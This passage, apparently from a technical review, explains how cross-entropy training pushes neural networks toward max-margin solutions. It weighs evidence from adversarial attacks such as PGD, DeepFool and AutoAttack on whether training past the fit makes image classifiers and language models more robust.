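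| Epoch | Average training loss | Normalised margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.000057 | 99.3% |
| 75 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.000095 | 99.3% |
| 107 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.00013 | 99.3% |
| 935 | 10⁻¹²⁰ | 0.00046 | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸⁸² | 0.00118 | 99.1% |

The margins are tiny because Lyu and Li divided them by the product of the four layers' norms, so only their growth is informative. Between epochs 38 and 10,000, the normalised margin grew about 21-fold, while the network's test accuracy fell by 0.2 points.

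The normalised margin also rose in a 14-layer version of VGGNet, a standard convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 under both learning-rate schemes. On both datasets, the margin also rose in networks with bias terms, which the theorem did not cover.

### Biases and residual connections

The network a·ReLU(wx + b) + c isn't homogeneous, because doubling all four weights multiplies the first term by 4 but the output bias c by only 2. If the weights grow by a factor of 100, the first term grows by a factor of 10,000 and c by only 100, so for large weights the network behaves almost like its first term alone.

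Cai and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem. They call a network near-homogeneous if the error in Euler's identity, θ·∇f − Lf, grows more slowly than ρ^L, and if f and its gradient also stay within certain growth limits. The definition covers networks with bias terms, residual connections or smooth activation functions such as GELU. It includes VGG networks, and ResNets of 18 to 152 layers if their batch normalisation is removed.

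The loss must also start lower than Lyu and Li require. Cai and colleagues need log(1/J) to exceed p(ρ) rather than zero, where p is a polynomial of degree at most L − 1 that bounds the difference between the network and its leading part. A modified margin, (log(1/J) − p(ρ))/ρ^L, then increases throughout training and approaches the normalised margin. The loss and the weight norm follow the same rates as before, and the direction converges. With an extra smoothness assumption, the limit satisfies the KKT conditions for the leading part of the network.

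For a network that is a sum of homogeneous parts of different degrees, this requirement on the loss implies that the highest-degree part classifies every training example correctly by itself. In a residual network, that part is the path through all the weight layers, so the shortcuts matter less as the weights grow. No real training run would get near the limit where the shortcuts are negligible. If the weight norm of an 18-layer network followed (log t)^(1/18) exactly, doubling the norm would require log t to grow by a factor of 2¹⁸, or 262,144.

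It is also hard to know when a given network meets the condition on the loss. Cai and colleagues prove that training that starts from zero weights meets it in one case, a two-layer residual network on symmetric, linearly separable data. For other networks, they show that weights meeting the condition exist as long as the leading part can separate the data, but this does not guarantee that training finds them.

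### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation takes the input of each hidden unit, subtracts its mean over the current batch, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Doubling the weights that feed into the unit doubles both the input and the standard deviation, so the result is unchanged. The network is therefore homogeneous of degree zero in those weights, but Cai and colleagues' definition requires a degree of at least 1. They leave normalisation layers, and the softmax attention in transformers, to future work.

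The usual normalised margin, which divides the margin by ρ^L, is not meaningful for networks with normalised units. Doubling all the weights that feed into those units lowers it without changing any scores.

For those weights the degree is zero, so Euler's identity becomes θ·∇J = 0 and the gradient is always at right angles to the weights. Gradient flow therefore never changes their length, but ordinary gradient descent lengthens them a little with every step. A step of a given size turns long weights less than short ones, so the effective learning rate falls. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) describes the same effect for layer normalisation, a variant that uses the statistics of a single example.

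Cross-entropy still has no minimum at finite scores, so training can keep increasing the scores by changing the output layer and the scales and shifts just before it. If the features that reach the output layer stopped changing, that layer would be a linear model, and gradient descent would turn its weights towards the max-margin direction for those features. In practice, the features also change, and a larger margin between features does not necessarily mean a larger distance between images.

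### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, so it eventually balances the growth that cross-entropy causes. Barron and colleagues worked out where this happens for AdamW, a widely used version of Adam with weight decay. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. It divides the first average by the square root of the second, plus a small constant ε that prevents division by zero.

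Suppose that training has come to rest. For a weight θ with gradient g and a decay strength of λ, the two forces cancel when

g/(|g| + ε) + λθ = 0.

When |g| is much larger than ε, the fraction is close to 1 or −1, so the weight gets a full-sized update however small its gradient is. When |g| is much smaller than ε, the update is only about g/ε, and it balances the decay when |g| is about ελ|θ|. Gradients shrink like e^(−m) as the logit margin m grows, so the margin stops near log(1/ε), which is 18.4 for the common setting ε = 10⁻⁸.

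To test the formula, Barron and colleagues trained networks to add numbers modulo 31, using a close relative of Adam and a corrected version of cross-entropy. With weight decay, the margins levelled off at the predicted value for each ε above zero. Without it they kept rising past that value. (Their margin compares the correct score with all its rivals combined, which with ten classes makes it at most 2.2 lower than the logit margin.)

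The normalised margin can keep growing after the logit margin reaches a limit, because the weights can still change direction. The balance acts like a penalty of strength ελ on the squared weights, which is very weak when ε is 10⁻⁸. Lyu and Li cite a proof by Wei and colleagues that in homogeneous networks, the global minimum of the loss with such a penalty approaches the max-margin direction as the penalty shrinks to zero. Training may not find that minimum.

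### Finite numerical precision

Computers store numbers with a limited number of significant digits. Standard software computes the loss −log(1/(1 + e^(−m))) by adding e^(−m) to 1, and if e^(−m) is too small, the sum rounds to exactly 1. The loss and the gradient that would raise the correct score are then exactly zero. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) call this Softmax Collapse in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*.

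It happens when the margin equals the number of significant bits times ln 2. Barron and colleagues give the values for three common number formats.

| Format | Significant bits | Margin at which the loss rounds to zero |
|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 8 | 5.5 |
| float32 | 24 | 16.6 |
| float64 | 53 | 36.7 |

Prieto and colleagues studied grokking, in which test accuracy rises long after the network has fitted its training data. They trained networks on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. On datasets of intermediate size, test accuracy began to rise, then stopped improving when Softmax Collapse set in. The collapse happened earlier in float32 than in float64. Setting the correct-class gradients to zero by hand stopped the improvement in much the same way.

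They also replaced the exponentials in the softmax with a function that grows more slowly, and the networks then generalised without weight decay. This is weaker evidence about rounding because the replacement also changes the loss's tail from exponential to polynomial, which affects the direction the weights approach.

Prieto and colleagues found that once a network fits its training data, the gradient points largely in a direction that scales up the scores without changing any prediction. In a homogeneous network, this is mostly the radial motion that cancels out of Lyu and Li's inequality. The logit margins grow quickly towards the rounding limit, while the normalised margin grows little. When they removed the component in this direction from each update, the networks generalised without the usual delay.

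The network still changes after rounding removes the gradient on the correct score, because the gradients that lower the wrong scores survive until m reaches about 88. The remaining gradients no longer sum to zero, and *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) shows by derivation that the output layer therefore receives a small net gradient on every such example.

With Adam, the loss can also spike after the halt. Barron and colleagues explain that Adam's running average of squared gradients decays while nearly all the gradients are zero. If a few examples then drop back below the limit, their gradients return and Adam divides them by a very small number, which produces a huge step. In one task without weight decay, such a spike cut test accuracy from 61% to 23%. Barron and colleagues' fix rearranges the formula so that it never adds e^(−m) to 1. With this fix, the margins passed 16.6 smoothly and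 test accuracy rose to 85%.

Lyu and Li also needed a workaround, because a loss of 10⁻⁸⁸² is far too small for float64 to represent. They tracked the logarithm of the loss and rescaled the gradients accordingly. In ordinary float32 training, their network would have reached the precision limit, a margin of about 16.6, before the first row of their table. At an average loss of 10⁻¹⁰, at most about 100 of the 60,000 images can have margins below that limit.

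Rounding is unlikely to explain much in the MNIST networks of von Berg and colleagues. They used PyTorch, which computes in float32 by default, and the 1% of training images their networks still misclassified had large gradients. Rounding could matter early in bf16, since a margin of 5.5 corresponds to a probability of only 0.996 for the correct class.

### How the optimiser determines the norm

Lyu and Li measure the weights by their Euclidean norm, which suits gradient descent, but other optimisers lead to other norms. Steepest descent with respect to a norm takes the step that lowers the loss fastest among all steps of the same length in that norm. The choice of norm matters even for a linear model with a single training point. In the table, the point is (3, 1) with a positive label, and training starts from zero weights.

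| Norm of the weights | Algorithm | Direction of the weights | Distance from the point to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of the sum of squares | Gradient descent | (3, 1) | 3.16 |
| Largest absolute weight | Sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount | (1, 1) | 2.83 |
| Sum of absolute weights | Coordinate descent, which moves only the weight with the largest gradient | (1, 0) | 3 |

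Each algorithm maximises the margin measured in its own norm. Only gradient descent maximises the margin in straight-line distance, which is the distance class stability measures.

*Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2024) extends Lyu and Li's theorem to steepest descent in any norm. Once a homogeneous network has a low enough loss, the smoothed margin relative to the algorithm's own norm never decreases, and the limit satisfies the corresponding KKT conditions. Splitting the weights' motion into radial and tangential parts makes sense only for the Euclidean norm, so the proof instead uses the fact that the norm of the weights cannot grow faster than the weights move.

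In one of their experiments, the choice of optimiser affected accuracy mostly before interpolation. The labels came from a sparse network, which favours coordinate descent. Using coordinate descent from the start gave much better test accuracy than gradient descent, but switching to it after the network had fitted the data helped only slightly. The switched runs ended with smaller margins, measured in coordinate descent's norm, than runs that used gradient descent throughout, so a larger margin does not explain the small gain.

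Adam resembles sign descent, because dividing each gradient by its typical size leaves mostly its sign. On pairs of MNIST digits, Tsilivis and colleagues found that after Adam had fit the training data, it at first increased the margin relative to the largest weight, as sign descent does. Once the loss was below about 10⁻⁷, that margin began to fall, and the margin relative to the Euclidean norm of the weights slowly rose. The change comes from ε, the constant Adam adds to the divisor. When gradients are much smaller than ε, Adam divides them all by nearly the same number and behaves like gradient descent. Earlier proofs that Adam favours the Euclidean margin describe this late phase. A typical run ends before reaching it, and a loss of 10⁻⁷ corresponds to an unnormalised margin of about 16, which is close to the limit of float32 precision.

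Muon is a newer optimiser for weight matrices. It averages recent gradients and sets all non-zero singular values of the resulting matrix to 1, so the update has the same strength in every direction it acts on. This is steepest descent with momentum under the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector.

*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) proves that the direction Muon's weights converge to satisfies the KKT conditions for maximising the margin relative to the largest spectral norm of any layer. For Adam without ε, the margin is relative to the largest absolute weight. The proof assumes a smooth homogeneous network, two classes, infinitely small steps and a learning rate that decays, nearly as fast as 1/t in a deep network. It also assumes that the weights converge in direction and that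 the limit has a positive margin.

One experiment tested the prediction by training two-layer networks to classify 2,048 MNIST digits as even or odd. Gradient descent reached the largest Euclidean margin, Muon the largest spectral margin, and Adam and a sign-based optimiser the largest margins relative to the largest weight. ReLU networks gave similar results, even though they seemed to violate the condition needed to extend the proof to them.

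In a fully connected ReLU network with one output and no biases or normalisation layers, the product of the layers' spectral norms is a Lipschitz constant. Muon's margin, which is the logit margin divided by the largest of these norms to the power L, is therefore a lower bound on the input margin, though usually a loose one. When Muon raises this ratio for the worst training example, it also raises the smallest input margin that the bound guarantees.

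Von Berg and colleagues used Muon for the hidden layers and Adam for the input and output layers, with a learning rate of 0.001. Gronich and Vardi also have a theorem for this combination. With equal learning rates, the relevant norm is either the largest spectral norm among the Muon layers or the largest absolute weight among the Adam parameters, whichever is greater. A layer can gain weights without increasing its largest absolute weight. If every output weight has the same size, an output layer with 2,048 inputs can produce scores 16 times as large as one with 128, given inputs of equal size. Margins normalised in this way are therefore hard to compare between widths, even where the theorem holds.

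The proved result does not apply to these networks, which used batch normalisation and either ReLUs or, in some cases, step-function units. They were also trained for at most seven epochs and did not reach interpolation. Von Berg and colleagues' claim that cross-entropy keeps increasing margins after the fit therefore extends a pattern proved for other networks, and supporting it for their own requires experiments that vary the length of training.

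## Do networks become harder to fool when training continues past the fit?

In most experiments that follow a network through training, the network becomes harder to fool after it has fitted its data. But many of the gains are small, and the evidence for the largest ones comes partly from an attack that can fail when a network's scores are large. Researchers have to measure robustness directly because the theorem about the normalised margin is about scores on the training set, not distances between images. Most of the gains also come later in training than the MNIST experiments of von Berg and colleagues, which lasted at most seven epochs.

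### Five checkpoints of an MNIST network

Lyu and Li attacked their convolutional MNIST network at the five checkpoints in the previous section's table, from epoch 38 to epoch 10,000. The network had already fit the training data at all five, and its normalised margin grew about 21-fold from the first to the last.

They used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the shortest change, in straight-line distance, that makes the network misclassify an image. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1. A change of length 0.3 could alter each of the 784 pixels by about 0.011, or roughly three of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary image file.

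On the training images, robust accuracy at radii below about 0.3 rose from each checkpoint to the next. At larger radii, it rose up to the fourth checkpoint, at epoch 935. The last checkpoint was always clearly better than the first, but at some radii it was little or no better than the three in between. On the test images, the five checkpoints had almost the same robust accuracy at radii below 0.2, and at larger radii they followed much the same pattern as on the training images.

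Robust accuracy at a small radius depends on the images closest to a boundary, and the theorem is about the training example with the smallest margin. The last 9,000 epochs, during which the normalised margin grew 2.6-fold, may therefore have helped the training images with the smallest margins more than typical ones. Lyu and Li note that margin and robustness grew at different speeds, and suggest that the network's Lipschitz constant may have changed as well.

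The experiment doesn't cover the first epochs after the fit. The average training loss was already 10⁻¹⁰ at the first checkpoint, which an ordinary training run is unlikely to reach.

### From the first epoch without errors to the last

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied more networks under a more ordinary training recipe. They trained a VGG network, a ResNet and a DenseNet, all standard convolutional networks, on each of seven image datasets from MNIST to ImageNet. They trained for 350 epochs (300 on ImageNet) with momentum, weight decay and two tenfold cuts in the learning rate.

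Papyan and colleagues then ran an attack called DeepFool on 100 test images for each of the 21 networks. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current point, steps to the nearest boundary of that linear approximation, and repeats this until the prediction changes. They divided the length of the change to each image by the length of the image and averaged the results. Since any change of prediction counts, this measure resembles class stability, except that the distances are relative to the length of the image.

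From the first epoch with zero training error to the last epoch, the measure rose by a median of 0.0252 and a mean of 0.2452. The mean is almost ten times the median, so a minority of the 21 networks must account for most of the increase. At least 11 networks gained no more than 0.0252 each, so those 11 contributed at most 0.28 to the total gain of 5.15. The other ten must have gained at least 0.49 on average, about half the length of an image.

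Such gains might be real on easy datasets such as MNIST, where it often takes a large change to alter a prediction. They might also come from images on which DeepFool missed a much closer boundary. The median better represents a typical network, and it corresponds to 2.5% of an image's length.

The extra epochs may not account for all of the gain. If a network fitted its data before one of the learning-rate cuts, that cut could have contributed. Papyan and colleagues also tried 25 learning rates for each network (10 on ImageNet) and kept the one with the lowest test error in the final epoch, which could favour runs that improved late. Test accuracy rose by a median of 0.35 percentage points over the same period and fell in three of the 21 networks.

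They connect the gain in robustness with neural collapse, a change in the network's features, which are the outputs of its last hidden layer. As training continues past the fit, the features of each class gather around their mean, and the class means move towards being equally far apart. This produces a large margin between features, but not necessarily a large distance between images.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, tested whether neural collapse persists under attack. They trained a VGG network and a ResNet-18 for 400 epochs, well past zero training error, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They attacked the images with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves an image in the direction that raises the loss and brings it back whenever it leaves the permitted radius.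 Here the radius limited how much each pixel could change (8/255, or about 0.031) rather than the straight-line distance from the original image.

Ten steps of PGD reduced accuracy to 0% and moved the features of the attacked images from near their own class mean to near another's. But random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 hardly changed how the features were arranged. Su and colleagues also trained networks with TRADES, a method that includes attacked images in the training loss. These networks became robust without neural collapse, so collapse isn't necessary for robustness either.

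The two sets of results are compatible. Changing every pixel by 8/255 moves a typical CIFAR-10 image by about an eighth of its length after the usual standardisation, which is five times the median gain that Papyan and colleagues measured. A network's boundaries can therefore move away from its test images by the median gain and still leave every image within reach of the attack.

### Robustness that arrives late

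Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, reported much larger gains. They attacked networks with PGD throughout training and found that robust accuracy began to rise long after test accuracy had levelled off, which they call delayed robustness. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with Adam, the rise began after about 10,000 steps, and by 200,000 steps robust accuracy was almost as high as test accuracy.

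The delay was also long on MNIST. A fully connected network with four layers of 200 units trained on 1,000 images, and its robust accuracy began to rise after about 10,000 steps, or 2,000 epochs at a batch size of 200. Humayun and colleagues saw the same pattern in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, in a ResNet-18 on Imagenette (ten classes of ImageNet), and in a small GPT-style language model trained on Shakespeare.

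Robust accuracy didn't always increase steadily. It repeatedly rose and fell in an MNIST network whose initial weights were eight times the normal size. Comparing two snapshots of such a network could suggest a gain or a loss, depending on their timing.

Humayun and colleagues explain the delay through the geometry of ReLU networks. A ReLU unit switches between zero and a positive output where its input crosses zero. These switching points divide the space of images into regions, and the network is linear within each region. Local complexity is the number of units that switch within a small neighbourhood of an image. In most of their experiments, local complexity fell at the start of training, rose until about the time of interpolation, and then fell again as the switching points moved away from the data and gathered near the boundary between classes. Robustness improved during this last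 phase, which they call region migration.

A large linear region around an image is not enough to make the network robust there. Low local complexity means the network has few bends near the image, but its slope can still be steep, and for a given logit margin, a steeper slope puts the decision boundary closer to the image.

Robustness gains came earlier with wider or deeper networks, larger batches and more correctly labelled data. Humayun and colleagues varied the width from 20 to 2,000 units on MNIST, and raised the number of filters in a ResNet-18 from 16 to 64 on CIFAR-10. Comparing widths at a fixed training step could therefore mean measuring a wide network after its gain and a narrow one before it.

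Adding batch normalisation prevented or greatly delayed the robustness gain in both a ResNet-18 and a smaller convolutional network. Humayun and colleagues argue that it does this by keeping the switching points close to the training data. Von Berg and colleagues used batch normalisation in their MNIST networks, so delayed robustness is weak evidence about what longer training would do to those networks.

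Batch normalisation may also explain why Su and colleagues saw no lasting robustness. Their VGG network used it, as ResNets usually do, and they trained with stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam. With batches of 128, their 400 epochs on CIFAR-10 came to about 156,000 steps, not far short of the 200,000 after which Humayun and colleagues reported near-complete robustness. But the two results may also differ because PGD worked on one group of networks and failed on the other.

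### How large scores can defeat an attack

PGD usually follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image. If z_y is the score of the correct class y, and p_i is the probability of class i, this gradient is

−(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ p_i∇z_i,

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. Both parts contain the small quantities that slow training down after the fit. Once p_y is close to 1, the gradient is close to zero, and with limited numerical precision it can be exactly zero. The attack then has no direction to follow, stays where it started, and records the image as robust.

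For example, the cat picture from the first section has scores of 3, 1 and 0 and an input margin of 0.4, so an attack with a radius of 0.5 should succeed. Multiplying every score by 60 gives 180, 60 and 0, and the probability of chicken becomes about e⁻¹²⁰, which rounds to zero in float32. If PGD starts at the picture itself, it never moves, so the picture appears robust at radius 0.5 although the boundary is still 0.4 away.

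In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) showed on a published CIFAR-10 model that large scores can make an attack fail. They ran 100 steps of PGD on 1,000 test images with a radius of 0.031 per pixel, then repeated the attack after dividing all the scores by 10, 100 and 1,000. With the original scores, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. After division, the attack found many more errors. Dividing the scores changes neither the predictions nor the input margins, so the model was just as vulnerable with the original scores.

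This error matters for studies of training length because training with cross-entropy keeps raising the scores after the network fits the data. PGD can therefore become weaker as training continues, and the network can seem more robust even if its decision boundaries don't move.

One remedy is to drop the probabilities and maximise the highest wrong score minus the correct score. The Carlini–Wagner attack works this way. Its gradient doesn't vanish when p_y approaches 1, but Croce and Hein point out that the loss still grows with the scores, so an extreme scale could in principle cause trouble. They propose dividing by another score difference:

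DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

DLR stands for difference of logits ratio. For the cat picture, the DLR loss is −(3 − 1)/(3 − 0) = −0.67. Multiplying the scores by 60 gives −(180 − 60)/(180 − 0), which is still −0.67. Adding the same number to all the scores doesn't change the loss either. The loss is between −1 and 0 for a correct prediction and positive only for a wrong one, so an attack that maximizes it is aiming for the same errors that researchers count.

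Croce and Hein compared the losses on 43 models trained to resist attacks on individual pixels. Using their improved version of PGD, they measured an average robust accuracy of 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the plain score difference and 48.5% with DLR. The choice of loss made little difference on models trained to resist changes measured by straight-line distance.

AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are runs of the improved PGD, one under cross-entropy and one under DLR. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest successful change, and the fourth, Square Attack, needs no gradients because it tries random changes and keeps those that help. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. The standard version takes 100 steps for each gradient-based run and allows Square Attack 5,000 queries. In tests on more than 50 models from 35 papers, all but two had a lower robust accuracy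 under AutoAttack than the papers had reported, and for 13 models the difference exceeded ten percentage points.

The rise in robust accuracy that Lyu and Li measured on MNIST probably did not come from large scores defeating the attack. Their losses imply that the logit margins of the closest training images rose from roughly 20 at epoch 38 to about 2,000 at epoch 10,000. At the last checkpoint, PGD with cross-entropy in float32 would have had a zero gradient on every training image. Lyu and Li used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which avoids this failure, and their curves kept the same shapes and relative positions when they varied the attack's learning rate and other settings. The margins also grew about sevenfold between the last two checkpoints, while robust accuracy at some radii hardly changed. If large scores had been defeating the attack, robust accuracy should have kept rising.

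The objection also does not apply to DeepFool, which divides score differences by their own gradients, so the scale cancels. Papyan and colleagues' measurements can still be too high where the linear approximation is poor. A failed attack cannot explain the 0% accuracy in Su and colleagues' results, because it would have left accuracy high.

The results of Humayun and colleagues are more open to doubt, because most of them come from PGD on networks without weight decay. Their attack had a second weakness on CIFAR-10, where it took ten steps of 0.0156 and so could move a pixel by at most 0.156. Unless it started from a random point, it could not use the full range allowed by the two largest radii, 0.16 and 0.20. They did run AutoAttack, a stronger attack, in one experiment, and the network's robust accuracy still increased. That network's test accuracy also rose late.

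### Delayed robustness under AutoAttack

In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) used AutoAttack to test several kinds of network at different points in training, and again found that robust accuracy rose late while local complexity fell. The networks included vision transformers (ViTs), which process an image as a sequence of patches, and Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. For the language models, the attack changed the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent pieces of text.

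| Network | Data | Largest change to each input value |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network with residual connections | MNIST | 0.03 |
| ResNet-18 and ViT Tiny | CIFAR-10 | 0.0025 |
| ViT Small | Imagenette | 0.0025 |
| GPT | Shakespeare | 0.01, in the embeddings |
| Pythia 160M | The Pile, a large text collection | 0.001, in the embeddings |

Fahradyan and colleagues used a lighter version of AutoAttack than the standard one, with ten steps and five restarts for the gradient-based attacks and 2,000 queries for Square Attack. It still included DLR and FAB, so large scores alone are unlikely to have produced the gains. They ran Square Attack, the only part that needs no gradients, just on images, so the evidence is weaker for the language models.

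The small radii limit what the CIFAR-10 result confirms. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, neighbouring grey levels in an ordinary image file are 0.0039 apart, so such a file cannot store a change as small as 0.0025. The smallest radius Humayun and colleagues used was 12 times as large. The AutoAttack result therefore supports a late gain in robustness on CIFAR-10, but not their report of robust accuracy close to test accuracy at radii of 0.03 and above.

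On MNIST, the radius was the same as the smallest one that Humayun and colleagues used, and the MNIST network was trained with squared error, which pulls the scores towards fixed targets. With targets of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the nine others, a perfectly fitted example gives the correct class a softmax probability of only 0.23, so the cross-entropy gradient in PGD is far from vanishing. Because the targets are fixed, the unlimited margin growth that occurs under cross-entropy cannot explain this gain. Some other change during post-fit training must have made the network more robust, and it might contribute in networks trained with cross-entropy too.

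Fahradyan and colleagues propose that the change involves massive activations, a few values inside a network that grow orders of magnitude larger than the rest. If one of these values dominates the input to a ReLU unit, a small change to the image cannot switch the unit on or off, so local complexity is low. They prove this for fully connected ReLU networks with residual connections, provided the large value dominates in every layer and each unit gives it enough weight.

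To test the idea, they zeroed the largest activations in trained networks and compared the result with zeroing the same number of activations chosen at random. Consistency in the table is the share of predictions, correct or not, that stay the same under attack.

| Network | Activations set to zero | Accuracy | Consistency | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny | None | 71.9% | 39.8% | 47.6 |
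| ViT Tiny | Largest 4 | 59.4% | 21.9% | 62.0 |
| ViT Tiny | Random 4 | 71.7% | 38.8% | 47.2 |
| GPT | None | 63.5% | 59.4% | 11.7 |
| GPT | Largest 4 | 26.0% | 2.0% | 43.1 |
| GPT | Random 4 | 63.7% | 57.3% | 11.6 |
| Pythia 160M | None | 41.2% | 6.6% | 2,483 |
| Pythia 160M | Largest 6 | 21.1% | 1.0% | 3,256 |
| Pythia 160M | Random 6 | 40.6% | 6.1% | 2,518 |

Removing the largest activations raised local complexity and made predictions easier to change in all three networks. But it also reduced accuracy, from 63.5% to 26.0% in GPT, and a damaged network may be easier to fool for many reasons. The random removals are a weak control because zeroing a huge value disturbs a network much more than zeroing an ordinary one. The test shows that the trained networks depend on these activations, but the activations' growth may not be what made the networks robust during training.

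The networks had little robustness even before anything was removed. The first row for each network shows that the attack changed about 60% of ViT Tiny's predictions and 93% of Pythia 160M's.

In a larger Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, robustness rose together with the massive activations, but relatively earlier in training than in the smaller experiments. Fahradyan and colleagues suggest that the much larger dataset shortened the delay, consistent with the earlier finding that the gain comes sooner with more data. But the Pythia results provide little evidence about post-fit training. Pythia 160M predicted only 41% of the next tokens correctly, so it was far from interpolation, and its robustness grew while it was still learning to fit the text.

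## How can one margin grow while the distance to the decision boundary does not?

The max-margin theorems describe the smallest margin in the training set, measured in scores, while class stability is an average distance to the decision boundary. Training can therefore increase the smallest margin, as the theorems predict, while class stability stays the same or falls. This may happen because the other margins shrink, because the scores become steeper as they grow, or because the weights that training tends towards put the boundary close to most of the data.

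### A larger minimum and a smaller average

For a linear model with two classes, we can calculate which weights w make the average signed distance to the decision boundary largest. As before, let z be an input multiplied by its label. The example's signed distance to the boundary is w·z/‖w‖, which is negative if the model misclassifies the example. The average signed distance is therefore w·z̄/‖w‖, where z̄ is the average of the points z. This is largest when w points in the same direction as z̄, and its maximum is the length of z̄.

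Gradient descent from zero weights takes its first step in this direction, because all examples count equally in the gradient at that point. No later direction can give a larger average, because turning the weights away from z̄ by an angle φ makes the average ‖z̄‖ cos φ.

In the two-point example with z₁ = (0, 1) and z₂ = (4, 2), the average point is (2, 1.5), so the average distance to the decision boundary after the first step is 2.5. As the weights turn towards the max-margin direction, the average falls to 2.4 after ten steps, 2.0 after 100 and 1.8 after 1,000, approaching a limit of 1.5. It falls because the farther point's distance shrinks by 2.4 in the limit, while the nearer point's distance grows by only 0.4, from 0.6 to 1.

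The conclusion for the training set also holds for class stability, which counts the distance of a misclassified example as positive. Once the model classifies every example correctly, the signed and unsigned averages are the same, and after the first step the unsigned average is at least as large as the signed one. So when a linear model that starts from zero and has no constant term interpolates its training data, its average distance cannot be larger than it was after one step. A model that starts elsewhere may begin with a lower average, which can then rise.

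Whether the turn makes the model more robust depends on the attack radius. Robust accuracy on the two points rises from 50% after the first step to 100% in the limit at radius 0.8, but falls from 50% to zero at radius 3.

Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, found the same pattern on real data. They trained a logistic regression to tell zeros from ones in MNIST, which are linearly separable, and calculated the distances exactly. The smallest distance rose until it approached that of the support vector machine. The average distance fell sharply in the first few epochs and kept falling after training error reached zero. It also fell on the test images, where error never rose, so overfitting does not explain the decline. Wu and Yu point out that the two distances need not conflict. In a highly symmetric dataset, for instance, the average point can lie along the max-margin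 direction, and then the same weights maximise both.

They also trained six multiclass models: a logistic regression, a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units and a convolutional network, each on MNIST and on CIFAR-10. The logistic regressions trained for 1,000 epochs and the other models for 200. In five of the six, the smallest margin kept rising while the average kept falling. The exception was the convolutional network on MNIST, whose average did not trend downward and stayed between 0.94 and 1.08. Wu and Yu suggest that their estimates may be too inaccurate to show a trend in such a narrow range.

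The estimates for the nonlinear networks are less reliable than the exact distances. For each of 500 images, Wu and Yu divided the score differences by a local Lipschitz constant, which they estimated as the steepest gradient at 51,200 random points within distance 5 of the image. If the network becomes steeper at some of those points, the estimate falls even if the boundary has not moved. The random points can also miss the steepest place, so the estimate isn't a guaranteed lower bound on the distance.

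Robust accuracy under a PGD attack gives a partial check on the distance estimates for the trained networks. For the one-hidden-layer network on MNIST, the estimated average distance to the decision boundary was 0.80. The network's robust accuracy was 89% at radius 0.5, 49% at 1.0, 16% at 1.5 and 5% at 2.0. The area under this curve, which also estimates the average distance, is about 1.0, so the two measurements roughly agree.

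Robust accuracy and estimated distance disagree for the convolutional network that was the exception. Its robust accuracy under PGD was 87.5% at radius 2.0, which would mean an average distance of at least 1.75, but the estimated average was 1.01. A version trained with a penalty that limits the Lipschitz constant had a larger estimated average, 1.34, but its robust accuracy at the same radius was only 27%. The attack may therefore have been failing on the ordinary network, as PGD can when scores are large, so the exception remains unresolved.

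These networks can have a larger average distance to the decision boundary than ordinary training gives them. Wu and Yu added a loss term that rewards a larger average margin in the last hidden layer's features and a penalty that keeps each layer's Lipschitz constant close to 1. For the one-hidden-layer network on MNIST, this raised the estimated average distance from 0.80 to 1.41 and robust accuracy at radius 1.0 from 49% to 81%. Ordinary accuracy fell from 98.2% to 96.0%.

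### Distances that peak after the first epoch

Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, tracked the average distance to the decision boundary with a different method. After every epoch, they ran DeepFool on 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images. If the attack failed on an image, they added random noise and tried again until it succeeded, so the average included no failed attacks.

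For a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale clothing images, the average distance to the decision boundary was tiny before training and peaked after the first epoch. It then fell, quickly at first and more slowly later, and stayed below that peak for the rest of the 40 epochs shown. The average was almost the same for training and test images. For a fully connected network on MNIST, the distance declined slightly after the first epoch, even though training and test errors were soon close to zero.

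Part of the decline occurs because newly correct images lower the average distance for correctly classified images. Misclassified images lay much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and training with cross-entropy moves the boundary towards them and then past them, so their distance is small when they first become correct. Mickisch and colleagues found that this did not account for the whole decline, because the boundary also moved closer to correctly classified images in general.

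Limited capacity does not seem to be the cause either. When Mickisch and colleagues replaced half of each batch with images altered by PGD, the same architecture kept a much larger average distance to the decision boundary on Fashion-MNIST, and that distance declined only slightly during training. On MNIST, it rose a little.

Much of the decline on Fashion-MNIST came before the network had fitted its data, whereas Papyan and colleagues measured the gains they found with DeepFool only from the point when training error reached zero. These seemingly contradictory results could both hold if the average distance falls while a network is learning to fit its last difficult examples and recovers slightly afterwards.

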